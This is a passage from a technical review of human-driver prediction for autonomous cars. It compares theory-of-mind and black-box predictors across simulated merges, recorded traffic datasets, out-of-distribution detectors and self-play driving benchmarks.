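| Myopic | The black-box model overtook at about 500 samples |
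| Panicking | The black-box model finished far ahead |

The myopic driver shows most clearly how the black-box robot came to outperform the theory-of-mind robot. With no data, the robot drove straight into the other car whichever model it used. By 250 samples, the theory-of-mind robot had learned to change lanes and go round, while the black-box robot was still hitting the car. By 2,500 samples, the theory-of-mind robot was driving much as before, but the black-box robot had learned to stay mostly in its lane and make the human move out of the way. The black-box model had learned something about this driver that the theory-of-mind model could not express with any choice of weights.

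The panicking driver stops when the robot gets close. Even with the most training data, the theory-of-mind robot scraped past the stopped car, while the black-box robot changed lanes and passed at full speed.

With the original driver, the black-box model had needed about a hundred times as much data as theory of mind to come close to it. It therefore probably surpassed theory of mind at 500 samples more because theory of mind levelled off early than because the network learned fast. The black-box model's samples were also harder to collect, because only that model needed on-policy data. A robot that meets a stranger for ten seconds could not collect that much data, so this kind of retraining suits types of driver that the robot will meet again.

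### The tipping point

Swamy and colleagues concluded that there is a "tipping point" in how wrong the theory-of-mind assumptions can be. Below that point, the theory-of-mind model stays ahead. Near it, the black-box model eventually overtakes, and well beyond it, the theory-of-mind model is drastically worse. They attribute this to the same trade-off between bias and variance as before. A flexible network starts with high variance, so its predictions depend heavily on which examples it saw. The variance shrinks as the network sees more examples, but the bias from wrong assumptions remains.

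A simple formula shows how the two combine. Suppose that after $n$ samples the average squared prediction errors are

$$E_{\text{ToM}} = b^2 + \frac{k_T}{n}, \qquad E_{\text{BB}} = \frac{k_B}{n}$$

where $b$ is the bias from the wrong assumptions, and $k_T$ and $k_B$ measure how much each model suffers from a shortage of data. The black-box model has the larger $k$. The errors are equal when

$$n^* = \frac{k_B - k_T}{b^2}$$

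With made-up values of $k_T = 10$ and $k_B = 100$, the crossover comes at 500 samples if the squared bias is 0.18, at 900 if it is 0.10, and at 3,000 if it is 0.03. In the last case, theory of mind would still be ahead in an experiment that stopped at 2,500 samples.

The tipping point therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the change. With 400 samples, theory of mind was still ahead for both the nonisotropic-distance and myopic drivers. The mild changes may also have had crossovers that would only appear with more data than the team collected. But the formula assumes that every driver is equally hard for a network to learn and that lower prediction error brings higher reward. The second assumption failed in the redesigned task.

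Swamy and colleagues state in the abstract of their first version that black-box approaches "eventually dominate" given enough interaction data. A summary in the Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality* repeats this and adds that the black-box model vastly surpasses theory of mind when the assumptions are badly wrong. In the same issue, Rohin Shah likens the result to a general pattern in which structured methods do better with scarce data and less structured ones with plentiful data. Both the abstract and the summary predate the redesign, in which the black-box model did not overtake theory of mind.

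### Retraining when the robot starts ahead of the human

In the merge, the theory-of-mind model again did better than the black-box model at first with every changed driver. Given enough data, the black-box model matched it on most of these drivers but never surpassed it. The team had expected the black-box model to do better eventually, and called the result surprising.

The black-box model had examples of merging to learn from. Where possible, the team gave it idealised data from a robot that planned with an exact model of the changed driver. Data from a robot that planned with the original driver's model worked about as well. The data therefore did not have to come from a robot that already had a model of the changed driver, but they did have to include attempts to merge.

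Part of the explanation is a ceiling on the scores. With some of the slower drivers, the merge was so easy that the theory-of-mind robot got the maximum reward before it had any interaction data, so the black-box model could at best match it. The results with the panicking driver resembled those with the bounded-controls and myopic drivers, so the team left them off the chart. In the first task, by contrast, theory of mind had done worst with the panicking driver.

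With the aggressive driver, who tries to stay in front of the robot, the black-box robot's reward did not improve with more data. The theory-of-mind robot did better, even though it overestimated how much the driver would slow down for a merge. Retraining could not fully correct this error, because the aggressive driver is attracted to a spot ahead of the robot, and changing the weight on the old proximity feature does not move that feature's centre.

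The wrong prediction made merging look like the best plan over the few steps the planner considered. Merging was not actually the best plan over those steps, given how the aggressive driver behaves, but it earned more over the whole drive because the robot ended up ahead of the human with a clear lane.

### How a wrong prediction can help, and how it can cause a crash

Suppose that a drive lasts 20 steps and the planner looks only 5 steps ahead. The robot can merge or wait, and it may meet either of two drivers who differ from the model's prediction. The first brakes a little, less than predicted, and the second speeds up and closes the gap. With made-up rewards:

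| Robot's choice | Predicted reward, first 5 steps | Actual reward, first 5 steps | Actual reward, last 15 steps | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, beside either driver | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Merge, beside the driver who brakes a little | 7 | 3 | 20 | 23 |
| Merge, beside the driver who closes the gap | 7 | −20 | 0 | −20 |

Beside the first driver, a robot with perfect predictions values merging at 3 and waiting at 5 over the first 5 steps, so it waits and earns 15 over all 20 steps. A robot with the wrong predictions values merging at 7 and waiting at 5, so it merges and earns 23. It earns more because its prediction error partly offsets a planning error. The planner leaves out the last 15 steps, where merging is worth 10 more than waiting, but the wrong predictions overstate the value of merging by 4 in the first 5 steps.

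More generally, let $A_{\text{near}}$ be the true advantage of merging within the planner's horizon, $A_{\text{far}}$ the advantage after it, and $e$ the amount by which the predictor overrates merging. The planner merges when

$$A_{\text{near}} + e > 0$$

but merging is the better choice when

$$A_{\text{near}} + A_{\text{far}} > 0$$

The prediction error stands in for the future that the planner leaves out. Beside the first driver, $A_{\text{near}}$ is −2 and $A_{\text{far}}$ is 10, so any error above 2 leads to the better choice. (The example treats the decision as final. A robot that replans at every step has to keep overrating the merge until it is in the new lane.)

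With the second driver, the same prediction leads to a crash, and merging earns −20 instead of the predicted 7. A planner with accurate predictions would have avoided the crash even with its short horizon, because the collision happens within the first 5 steps. Across a mixture of the two drivers, the robot with wrong predictions earns more on average only if fewer than about 19% of the drivers close the gap.

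A planner that looked 20 steps ahead with accurate predictions would merge beside the first driver and wait beside the second, earning 23 and 15, the best result with each. But looking further ahead helps only if the predictions remain good for that long. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the planning horizon on four simulated control tasks and found that the best horizons were between 6 and 14 steps. Extending the horizon from 6 to 20 steps lowered the return on three of the tasks, by between 8.8% and 85.8%, because prediction errors compounded. Nan Jiang and others analysed this trade-off in 2015. According to *POMRL* (2022), they measured the reward lost by planning with an inaccurate model and defined the best horizon as the one that minimises this loss. With little data, this horizon can be shorter than the one over which the reward counts. A short horizon can therefore be a sensible response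 to a poor predictor, but it also creates the conditions in which a wrong prediction can earn more than an accurate one.

### Reward after transfer does not measure prediction

The same cancellation could occur in the transfer test, where theory of mind also did better than the black-box model beside the aggressive driver. The transferred model had not been trained on that driver, so it was even more likely to predict braking that would not happen. Its higher score is evidence that the robot drove in a way that earned reward, but not that the model predicted the driver well.

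This also weakens the earlier suggestion to compare each robot with one that has an exact model of the changed driver. If both use a 5-step planner, the robot with the exact model earns 15 beside the first driver in the example, and the robot with the wrong predictions earns 23. By that comparison, theory of mind would appear to be 8 points better than perfect prediction.

To separate the causes, researchers could report the prediction errors in the encounters each robot had and repeat the test with a longer planning horizon. As the horizon grows, an advantage should shrink if it comes from cancelled errors but persist if it comes from good predictions.

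### Objective mismatch

Engineers who build controllers from learned models had met a broader form of this problem. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, gave it the name *objective mismatch*. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns to predict how its environment will respond and then uses the predictions to choose its actions. Two separate optimisations take place:

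$$\text{Training: } \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(s_i' \mid s_i, a_i) \qquad \text{Control: } \arg\max_{a_{t:t+T}} \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=t}^{t+T} r(s_i, a_i)$$

Training chooses the model's parameters $\theta$ to make the observed next states $s_i'$ as probable as possible, given the preceding states $s_i$ and actions $a_i$. Planning then chooses actions to maximise the reward $r$ that the model predicts. Training does not use the reward, so it penalises two errors equally if the model gave the observed outcomes the same probability, even when one error would ruin a plan and the other occurs in a situation the agent will never face.

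Lambert and colleagues showed that the link between a model's accuracy and its reward can be weak, using a standard task in which a cart has to balance a pole. They started with a model that earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180, and searched for small changes to its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making the predictions less accurate. The altered model earned 98, although its measured accuracy had slightly improved. The search was designed to find a bad model, so ordinary training need not produce one like it. But they also compared 1,000 models trained in the usual way and found no clear relation between reward and accuracy measured over the whole range of possible situations.

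*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) identifies a more relevant quantity than average accuracy, the largest gap between the predicted and true reward of any plan the planner evaluates. If this gap is at most $\Delta$, the planner loses at most $2\Delta$, by the same argument that gave the limit of $2B$ for a changed driver. This limit covers only the steps the planner evaluates. In the worked example, merging beside the first driver loses the robot 2 units in the first 5 steps, well within the limit of 8, and then earns it 10 more than waiting.

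As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight in training to situations near the best course of action. The agent then learned from fewer examples, but it did worse when the training data lay too close to that course, because the model could not handle small departures from it. The idealised data in the driving study also worked better when mixed with other data. Both remedies require someone to know the best course of action in advance.

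Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction*, propose a remedy that doesn't require this knowledge. They update a model while a simulated robot is pushing objects, reaching for targets or finding its way through rooms. If the updates only reduce prediction error, the model learns about the actions that the robot takes and can stay wrong about the ones that would reach the goal. The on-policy black-box model got stuck in the same way when it never tried to merge. Mete and colleagues therefore add a second term, which favours models that predict success:

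$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction error on what the robot has observed, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}$ is the predicted distance from the goal under the plans being considered, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the optimism. When conditions differed from those in training, updating on prediction error alone raised the success rate by an average of 6.9 percentage points, while the optimistic updates raised it by 13.5. The optimistic models were not consistently better at predicting what the robot observed later. Reversing the sign of the second term to make the models pessimistic gave worse results than prediction error alone in both tasks where the team tried it. In one navigation task, both kinds of update made results worse.

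Theory of mind wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would make room, which was also a kind of optimism. Mete and colleagues' robot corrects its optimism with data from failed attempts, and a failed attempt to push a block does little harm. But a robot car that learns from failed merges would have to learn through near misses and crashes.

The planner can also be the weaker part of the system. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three models on navigating between two rooms. When the goal was far away, planning with either of the two models that had the most accurate one-step predictions did worse than random actions. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) left the predictor unchanged and replaced only the distance measure that the planner minimized, which raised the share of distant goals reached from 26% to 98%. The best measure was less accurate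 about straight-line distance than an alternative, but it added more distance for crossing the wall between the rooms, which is the information needed for planning.

In driving, too, the value of a predictor depends on the planner that uses it. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) paired several predictors with two planners in 50 scenes of recorded traffic and scored the driving from 0 to 1. One planner used only the most likely forecast for each road user, while the other kept contingency plans for several forecasts. With the simpler planner, a basic physics predictor scored 0.697 and Wayformer, the most accurate neural network, scored 0.654. With the contingency planner, Wayformer scored higher, at 0.837 against 0.748 for the physics predictor. The other road users replayed their recorded movements and could not react to the robot, so this test omits the robot's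 influence on people, which mattered most in the merge. With so few scenes, small differences in score are weak evidence, but the reversal is fairly large.

### What Swamy and colleagues expect in general

Despite their results in the merge, Swamy and colleagues expect black-box models to earn more reward than theory of mind in most settings, given enough data of the right kind. They think theory of mind benefited from its own mistakes because of their particular environment, and warn that in another environment those mistakes might combine especially badly with a short horizon. They also hope for hybrid methods that use the theory-of-mind assumptions while data are scarce and rely on them less as data accumulate.

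The bias-variance argument supports this expectation for prediction. A sufficiently flexible network can eventually represent the aggressive driver, unlike a theory of mind with the wrong features. Whether the robot also earns more reward depends on the planner, and the experimental evidence that it does is limited. The black-box model came to outperform the theory of mind with only three changed drivers, all in the first task, which the team later replaced. In the merge, it did well only with the idealised data.

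## Predictors tested on recorded traffic

Sun and colleagues tested both kinds of predictor on recorded traffic from real drivers, who do not match the theory-of-mind assumptions exactly. When the roads or the inputs changed, the neural network's average error grew roughly fivefold to twentyfold, while the planning-based predictor's grew by less than a third.

### Two predictors and one measure of error

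The recordings came from INTERACTION, a public dataset of traffic filmed by drones in the United States, China, Germany and Bulgaria. The predictors received the first 10 time steps of each 40-step example and forecast the other 30. At the dataset's usual ten steps per second, that is one second of history and three seconds of forecast.

The black-box model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time. Extra layers combined what it had computed about neighbouring cars. The theory-of-mind model was a planning-based predictor that learned its weights by inverse reinforcement learning. Its features covered speed, smoothness, distance from other cars and short-term goals such as an upcoming stop sign. Another compared the gap to the car in front with the gap given by the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for car-following.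 Because each driver's best plan depends on what the others do, the predictor forecast the most distant cars first and worked inwards to the car of interest.

Sun and colleagues scored both predictors by *average distance error*:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t\rVert$$

Here $\hat{p}_t$ is the forecast position at step $t$, $p_t$ is the real position, and $T$ is 30. The average error can be much smaller than the error at the end. If a forecast's error grows by 10 centimetres at each step, it reaches 3 metres after 30 steps, but the average is only 1.55 metres.

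### Three changes in the data

In the first test, the training data contained only cars that left a roundabout by one selected exit, and the test data included all the exits. In the second, Sun and colleagues trained the predictors on every exit of one map and tested them on different maps. In the third, they trained the predictors on all the maps but added random noise to the observed positions during testing. The noise had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, presumably in metres.

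| Change | Network, familiar data | Network, changed data | Planning-based, familiar data | Planning-based, changed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New exits | 0.527 m | 2.965 m | 0.721 m | 0.80 m |
| New maps | 0.367 m | 1.691 m | 0.822 m | 1.063 m |
| Noisy inputs | 0.356 m | 7.086 m | 0.819 m | 1.043 m |

On familiar data, wrong assumptions about real drivers made the planning-based predictor's error 37% larger than the network's in the first test and more than twice as large in the other two. The network's lead was probably smaller in the first test because that test had only 1,948 training examples. The second test had 39,764, but the network's error still more than quadrupled on new maps, so a lot of data from one place did not prepare it for another.

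The test with new exits favors the planning-based predictor. Sun and colleagues gave both predictors the path that each car would follow, including its exit. The planning-based predictor must follow this path, so it cannot forecast the wrong exit, but the network could ignore the path and often did. Some of the difference in this test therefore comes from how the predictors used the path, not from what they had learned about drivers.

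### How each predictor failed

Even on familiar data, the network tended to predict that cars stopped or crawling because of a stop sign or congestion would move forward when they hardly moved. With new exits, it sometimes predicted a sharp turn towards the exit it had trained on, and on new maps some of its predicted paths left the road. Noise produced similar mistakes.

The planning-based predictor handled the stops well because its features include stop signs and distance from other cars. It failed when the recorded path was wrong, because it followed the path anyway. A robot car with an error in its map could have the same problem. The predictor also produced some unnatural movements, which Sun and colleagues attribute to missing features or to an optimiser that returned a poor plan.

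Noise worsened this predictor's forecasts by distorting its estimates of speed and direction. If each position has an independent error of 0.1 metres, a speed calculated from two positions 0.1 seconds apart has a typical error of about 1.4 metres per second. In one example, the predictor forecast that a car would go much more slowly than it did.

### Switching when the network is likely to be wrong

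Sun and colleagues proposed using the network by default and switching to the planning-based predictor when a detector indicates that the network's forecast is probably bad. They tested four kinds of detector.

The first detector compares five networks with the same structure but different random starting weights. If their forecasts end in very different places, the robot switches. The second detector uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce fake driving histories and another learns to tell them from real ones. The robot switches when the second network classifies a new history as fake. This detector uses only the cars' past motion, not the map, and Sun and colleagues report no result for it on new maps.

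The third is a classifier trained on the network's mistakes. Sun and colleagues labelled a forecast as bad if its error was more than two standard deviations above the average for the training data. The fourth observes the human's actions and switches if the forecast gave them a low probability. Sun and colleagues tested this method with 5 and with 30 steps of observation.

The table gives each detector's accuracy in identifying bad forecasts on the changed data, followed by the average distance error after switching:

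| Method | New exits | New maps | Noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning-based predictor alone | 0.80 m | 1.06 m | 1.04 m |
| Disagreement among five networks | 83%, 1.27 m | 82%, 0.94 m | 82%, 2.27 m |
| Generative model of the history | 85%, 0.91 m | – | 87%, 1.46 m |
| Classifier of bad forecasts | 85%, 0.68 m | 93%, 0.74 m | 99%, 1.06 m |
| Watching the human for 5 steps | 89%, 0.82 m | 85%, 0.85 m | 95%, 1.52 m |
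| Watching the human for 30 steps | 100%, 0.62 m | 100%, 0.64 m | 100%, 0.90 m |

Every detector greatly reduced the network's error, but several did worse than using the planning-based predictor all the time. Disagreement among five networks was the least effective detector. The networks often made the same mistake, perhaps because similar training led them to similar rules. The classifier was the best of the detectors that could act immediately, and on familiar data it kept the error close to that of the network alone.

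The classifier worked on unfamiliar roads although it was trained only on familiar ones. Sun and colleagues think it learned signs that a forecast has gone wrong, such as a path that leaves the road or a car that ignores a stop sign. They warn that it would miss wrong but plausible forecasts. This is a serious limitation when the driver changes. If a network forecasts normal acceleration for a driver who accelerates slowly, the forecast path stays on the road and breaks no rules, so the classifier would probably accept it.

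Accuracy also doesn't fully measure a detector's value, because it counts small and large mistakes equally. On familiar data in the new-maps test, the detector that watched the human for 5 steps was right only 52% of the time. Using it still gave an error of 0.348 metres, slightly lower than the network's 0.367, presumably because it caught some of the largest mistakes.

### Watching whether the driver fits the forecast

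The detector based on the human's behavior is the most relevant to changed drivers, because it can work even when neither the road nor the forecast looks unusual. The idea is that a robot should lower its confidence in its predictor when the human repeatedly does things to which the predictor assigned a low probability. Sun and colleagues took this idea from *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018). Engineers are still developing the approach, for example in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026).

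The detector is perfectly accurate after 30 steps, but the forecast is also 30 steps long, so by then the robot has seen everything it was trying to predict. The errors at 30 steps are best read as what perfect switching could achieve. At ten steps per second, the robot would wait three seconds, in which a car at 15 metres per second travels 45 metres. Waiting only 5 steps would take half a second, in which the car travels 7.5 metres, but the detector makes more mistakes.

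Bayes' rule shows why some drivers take longer to detect than others. Let $F$ mean that the predictor fits this driver, and $\bar{F}$ that it does not. After $n$ actions $u_1, \dots, u_n$, treated as independent pieces of evidence, the odds are

$$\frac{P(F \mid u_1,\dots,u_n)}{P(\bar{F} \mid u_1,\dots,u_n)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\bar{F})}\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{P(u_t \mid F)}{P(u_t \mid \bar{F})}$$

Suppose the robot starts out 95% confident in its predictor, which is odds of 19 to 1. If each action is 0.4 times as probable under $F$ as under $\bar{F}$, its confidence falls below 50% after 4 steps. If the ratio is 0.9, this takes 28 steps. Small deviations are therefore the slowest to detect. The delay matters most when the driver is near a threshold between two manoeuvres.

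Some differences between drivers also show up too late. In the made-up merge, the original driver and the driver who cares less about danger both hold their speed while the robot waits. They act differently only once the robot starts to move over, so it can't tell beforehand which one it has met.

### Changed roads and changed drivers

The three tests changed the roads and the inputs but not the drivers' preferences. They support the claim that a planning-based predictor handles covariate shift better, which is one of the proposed reasons for its advantage in the simulation. They provide much less evidence about drivers whose preferences differ from those the predictor learned. The planning-based predictor's weights would then be wrong too, and switching to it might not help.

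Sun and colleagues also did not test how the forecasts affected a robot's driving. No robot took part in the recorded traffic, so the tests could not measure whether either predictor could forecast how people respond to a robot's merge. Both predictors were basic even for 2021. Sun and colleagues expected better networks to reduce the errors without removing the problem, and the results of newer tests largely support this.

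### Newer networks on unfamiliar scenes

*ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested four transformer-based predictors on about 45,000 scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Each predictor made six forecasts per scene, and only the one that ended closest to the truth counted toward its score. This scoring is generous because a robot has no way to identify that forecast in advance.

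The team withheld a different 15% of the scenes from training in each test. One set contained riskier scenes, another had different road layouts, and a third contained scenes crowded with road users who had no influence on the car of interest. The team deleted these road users before testing. For comparison, the team trained a simple network that received no map or information about other road users.

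| Withheld scenes | Change in final-position error, four transformers | Change, simple network |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | −0.7% to +1.3% | +1.2% |
| Riskier scenes | +8% to +21% | +3% |
| Different road layouts | +8% to +37% | −5% |
| Crowded scenes, irrelevant road users deleted | +21% to +27% | +12% |

These increases are far smaller than those in the 2021 tests, but the tests differ too much to show that networks have become that much more robust. The withheld scenes came from the same dataset as the training scenes, and the best-of-six score counts only the best of six predictions, so many mistakes don't affect it.

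The simple network's errors roughly indicate how difficult the withheld scenes were. The different layouts were mostly long, straight roads, and the network did better there than on the scenes it had trained for. The transformers did worse on these apparently easier roads, so their raw errors probably understate the effect of unfamiliarity. The black-box robot showed a similar pattern in the merge when its score fell beside slow drivers. In the crowded scenes, by contrast, perhaps half of the increase in error came from the scenes being harder.

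Distance errors also did not reflect all of the danger. The four transformers' forecasts came within 25 centimetres of another road user's real path 21% to 45% more often in the riskier scenes than in familiar ones. Navarro and colleagues trained each predictor only once per test, so small differences between the four are weak evidence that one is better than another.

### Another city or another country

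Demmler, Häringer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Features*, compared recordings from Stuttgart in Germany and Sunnyvale in California. They used QCNet, one of the leading prediction networks on a public benchmark, and measured average distance error for the best of six forecasts:

| Training data | Error in Stuttgart | Error in Sunnyvale |
|---|---|---|
| Stuttgart | 0.50 m | 0.39 m |
| Sunnyvale | 0.93 m | 0.43 m |
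| Both | 0.49 m | 0.35 m |

The network trained in Sunnyvale had nearly twice the error of the network trained in Stuttgart when both were tested in Stuttgart. In Sunnyvale, the Stuttgart network was slightly better than the one trained there. Demmler and colleagues point to the Sunnyvale dataset, which was smaller and less varied, to explain this asymmetry. A difference between German and American driving habits cannot easily explain it.

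They also trained QCNet on Argoverse 2, a larger American dataset of city driving, and tested it on their own mostly German recordings. Its error was 1.04 metres, compared with 0.47 for a network trained on those recordings. When only the most likely forecast counted, the errors were 2.15 and 0.99 metres. At a roundabout, which is rare in Argoverse 2, the forecasts of the network trained on that dataset sometimes left the road, much like those of the LSTM of 2021.

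A model moved to a new dataset can also make large errors for trivial reasons unrelated to how people drive. *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (2026) describes a planning model trained on data in which the y-axis points forwards and then given data in which the x-axis does. The mismatch led it to plan a path about 15 metres to the side when the car went 27 metres ahead, an error of 31.1 metres.

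### Does a larger difference do more harm?

Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of this question in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*. They converted 24 datasets to a common format, trained a reduced version of QCNet on each one and tested it on the other 23, which gave 552 pairs of training and test datasets. They also used a separate network to summarise each scene as 32 numbers, and measured how far apart the datasets were by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their summaries.

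The rank correlation between this distance and the prediction error was 0.811, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together, so larger differences generally came with larger errors. Unlike the driver study, this one measured the size of a change separately from the resulting error.

However, the separation was not complete, because the team tried several ways of calculating the divergence and chose among those that correlated best with the errors. The correlation of 0.811 is therefore probably somewhat optimistic. The choice of distance mattered even more, since the Wasserstein distance on the same summaries gave a correlation of only 0.48.

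One likely reason is that the Kullback-Leibler divergence, like transfer, depends on direction. Suppose speeds in two datasets are normally distributed with the same mean, but the standard deviation is three times as large in one as in the other. The divergence is 0.65 when the training data are the more varied and 2.90 when they are the less varied. A network trained on the more varied data has already been trained on the range of speeds in the other dataset, while a network trained on the less varied data has not. Stuttgart and Sunnyvale may be an example.

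Average speed was also the most informative of the simple differences between datasets that Westny and colleagues examined, with a rank correlation of 0.624 on its own. This fits the simulation, where slow drivers most clearly harmed the black-box model. But the datasets also differed in their roads, sensors and mix of cars and pedestrians, so the correlation does not isolate the harm caused by drivers.

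### Errors in how drivers interact

Two models with similar distance errors can differ in how well they capture the way drivers deal with one another. In *A Generative AI Agent to Emulate Interactive Human-driven Vehicles*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two models of human drivers at an American intersection in the INTERACTION data. Their average distance errors were almost the same, at 0.57 and 0.59 metres. The team also looked at how fast two cars were approaching each other when one finished adjusting its speed, and compared each model's distribution of these speeds with the real one. The first model scored 0.028 and the second 0.214, where 0 is a perfect match.

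When Hu and colleagues trained the better model on data from a different intersection, its score worsened from 0.028 to 0.124. Retraining it with one pass through the local data improved the score to 0.052. Across five such measures, retraining recovered between about a quarter and three quarters of the loss. It helped least with how long drivers spent adjusting their speed, the kind of detail a robot has to predict when merging.

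### Newer detectors and adaptation

Detecting an unfamiliar scene remains difficult. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, tested detectors on recordings from cities and weather absent from the training data. They report the probability that a detector gives a random unfamiliar scene a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50%. This probability was 51% and 52% for two older detectors that use five networks each, and 57% for the best earlier method.

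Their own method scored 71%. It uses the first half of a car's observed history to forecast the second half, then calculates how strongly the resulting error would push the network's internal values to change. The robot has already observed both halves, so it does not have to wait for new actions. Using only the size of the forecasting error scored 51%, no better than guessing. This is consistent with the 2021 tests, where watching the human worked, because a scene from a new city can still be easy to predict.

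De Vita and colleagues came closer to testing a change of driving style when they left particular behaviours out of the training data. The method scored 79% for cars that exceeded the median top speed and about 70% for left and right turns. But unfamiliar behaviour often produced a weaker signal than familiar behaviour, the reverse of the pattern the method relies on, so an engineer might not know in advance whether a strong or a weak signal indicates unfamiliar behaviour. Results also varied more between runs in these tests.

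A robot could also keep the network and adjust it to the driver. *Transferable and Adaptable Driving Behavior Prediction* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes a predictor that first forecasts which gap a driver will enter and then the path into it. The predictor describes gaps the same way at any intersection or roundabout, which helps it transfer between roads. As the robot observes a driver, it uses its recent forecasting errors to update part of the network. This could correct for someone who accelerates slowly, but like any method that learns from observed actions, it cannot correct for a reaction the driver has not yet shown.

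## Driving policies tested against unfamiliar traffic

Swamy and colleagues did not include model-free policies, which have no separate model of the human driver, in their transfer test. Such a policy makes no forecast that could be wrong, but it can still encounter situations that were rare or absent in training, and it may rely on reactions that the new driver doesn't have. Other researchers have since trained model-free policies in one kind of traffic and tested them in another.

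### Changing the simulated drivers by degrees

Kreidieh, Fu and Bayen (2022), in *Learning energy-efficient driving behaviors by imitating experts*, changed their simulated drivers by several amounts, which the driver study never did. Their policy learned by imitating an expert, a hand-written controller that smooths out stop-and-go traffic by matching the speed of the traffic further down the road. A real car would not know that speed, so the policy used only the car's own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. In a simulated mile of Los Angeles motorway with 5% of the cars automated, the policy raised fuel economy from 29.6 miles per gallon to 34.4, almost matching the expert's 34.5.

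The human drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration by the formula

$$\text{acceleration} = a\,\big(1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (s^*/s)^2\big), \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ the driver's desired speed, $s$ the gap to the car in front and $s^*$ the desired gap. The desired gap starts from a minimum $s_0$ and grows with the car's speed, scaled by the time headway $T$, and with $\Delta v$, the speed at which the gap is closing. The constant $b$ is a comfortable braking rate, and $\delta$ is usually 4. The maximum acceleration $a$ multiplies the whole bracket, so lowering it generally makes a driver respond more weakly both to an open road and to a gap that is too short.

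Kreidieh and colleagues varied $a$ and, separately, how readily the drivers changed lanes. Without retraining, the policy fell behind the expert only when the changes were large. Even then, it improved on all-human traffic wherever the expert did. This is better evidence than the driver study's that small changes do little harm, because comparing the policy with an expert among the same drivers largely removes the effect of task difficulty. The expert is an imperfect benchmark, though, since the policy did better than the expert when more of the cars were automated. Kreidieh and colleagues also tested the altered drivers at only one traffic volume and one downstream speed, and smoothing traffic requires much less negotiation than merging.

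The policy came closer to the expert when it also received five earlier observations. In the merge, however, the recent history was a likely cause of the black-box model's trouble with slow drivers. The training data may explain the difference. Kreidieh and colleagues trained their policy across a range of traffic volumes and downstream speeds, which exposed it to many different histories, while the black-box model learned from a single driver.

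### A self-play policy in eight kinds of traffic

BehaviorBench, a benchmark that Distelzweig and colleagues released in 2026, includes a much harder test. They trained a policy by self-play, in which copies of the same policy control all the cars. The training algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization, and the reward covered only reaching a goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Training lasted $10^{11}$ steps, each a tenth of a second of one car's driving, which adds up to more than 300 years. They then placed one car with this policy among eight kinds of traffic:

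- copies of the self-play policy
- IDM cars
- cars controlled by SMART, a network trained to imitate recorded human driving
- recorded cars, which repeat their original movements whatever the robot does
- aggressive, normal and cautious cars, all controlled by one network with different reward weights (three kinds)
- a mixture of those three styles

The cautious cars have a speed limit of 10 metres per second, half that of the normal cars. They also incur a penalty whenever they are less than eight seconds from hitting the car ahead at current speeds. For the normal cars, this threshold is three seconds.

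The score for each scene is

$$\text{Score} = (1 - C)(1 - O)\,G\,(0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{alignment}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{centre}})$$

where $C$ is 1 if the robot causes a collision, $O$ is 1 if it leaves the road and $G$ is 1 if it reaches its goal. A failure on any of these gives a score of zero. Otherwise the score depends on how comfortable the ride was and how well the car kept to its lane. Distelzweig and colleagues multiply the average by 100.

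The table compares the self-play policy with PDM (the Predictive Driver Model), a rule-based planner, on 1,000 scenes selected for being busy and interactive. PDM assumes that every other car will keep its current velocity, evaluates 15 ways of following its own lane and picks the best. The self-play policy's scores are averages over three training runs, but its collision rates appear to come from a single run.

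| Surrounding traffic | Score, self-play policy | Score, PDM | At-fault collisions, self-play policy | At-fault collisions, PDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 59.5 | 29.2 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| IDM | 45.1 | 24.1 | 4.0% | 1.7% |
| SMART | 47.2 | 30.4 | 4.6% | 1.0% |
| Recorded cars | 37.1 | 20.7 | 21.2% | 3.1% |
| Aggressive | 46.5 | 20.8 | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Normal | 42.6 | 14.0 | 5.0% | 4.4% |
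| Cautious | 40.1 | 8.4 | 5.1% | 6.9% |
| Mixture | 42.6 | 12.7 | 5.0% | 5.8% |

The policy's score of 59.5 was close to the most it could get, because its jerky ride and imprecise lane-keeping would have limited it to about 63 even if it had succeeded in every scene. It reached the goal in 97% of scenes when driving among copies of itself and in 80% when driving among IDM cars.

The team tested the policy at intervals up to the full $10^{11}$ training steps. Its collision rate among IDM cars stayed about ten times as high as among its own copies, with no steady improvement. A second policy, trained with extra rewards for comfort and lane-keeping, had an even wider gap.

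### How much of the drop is overfitting?

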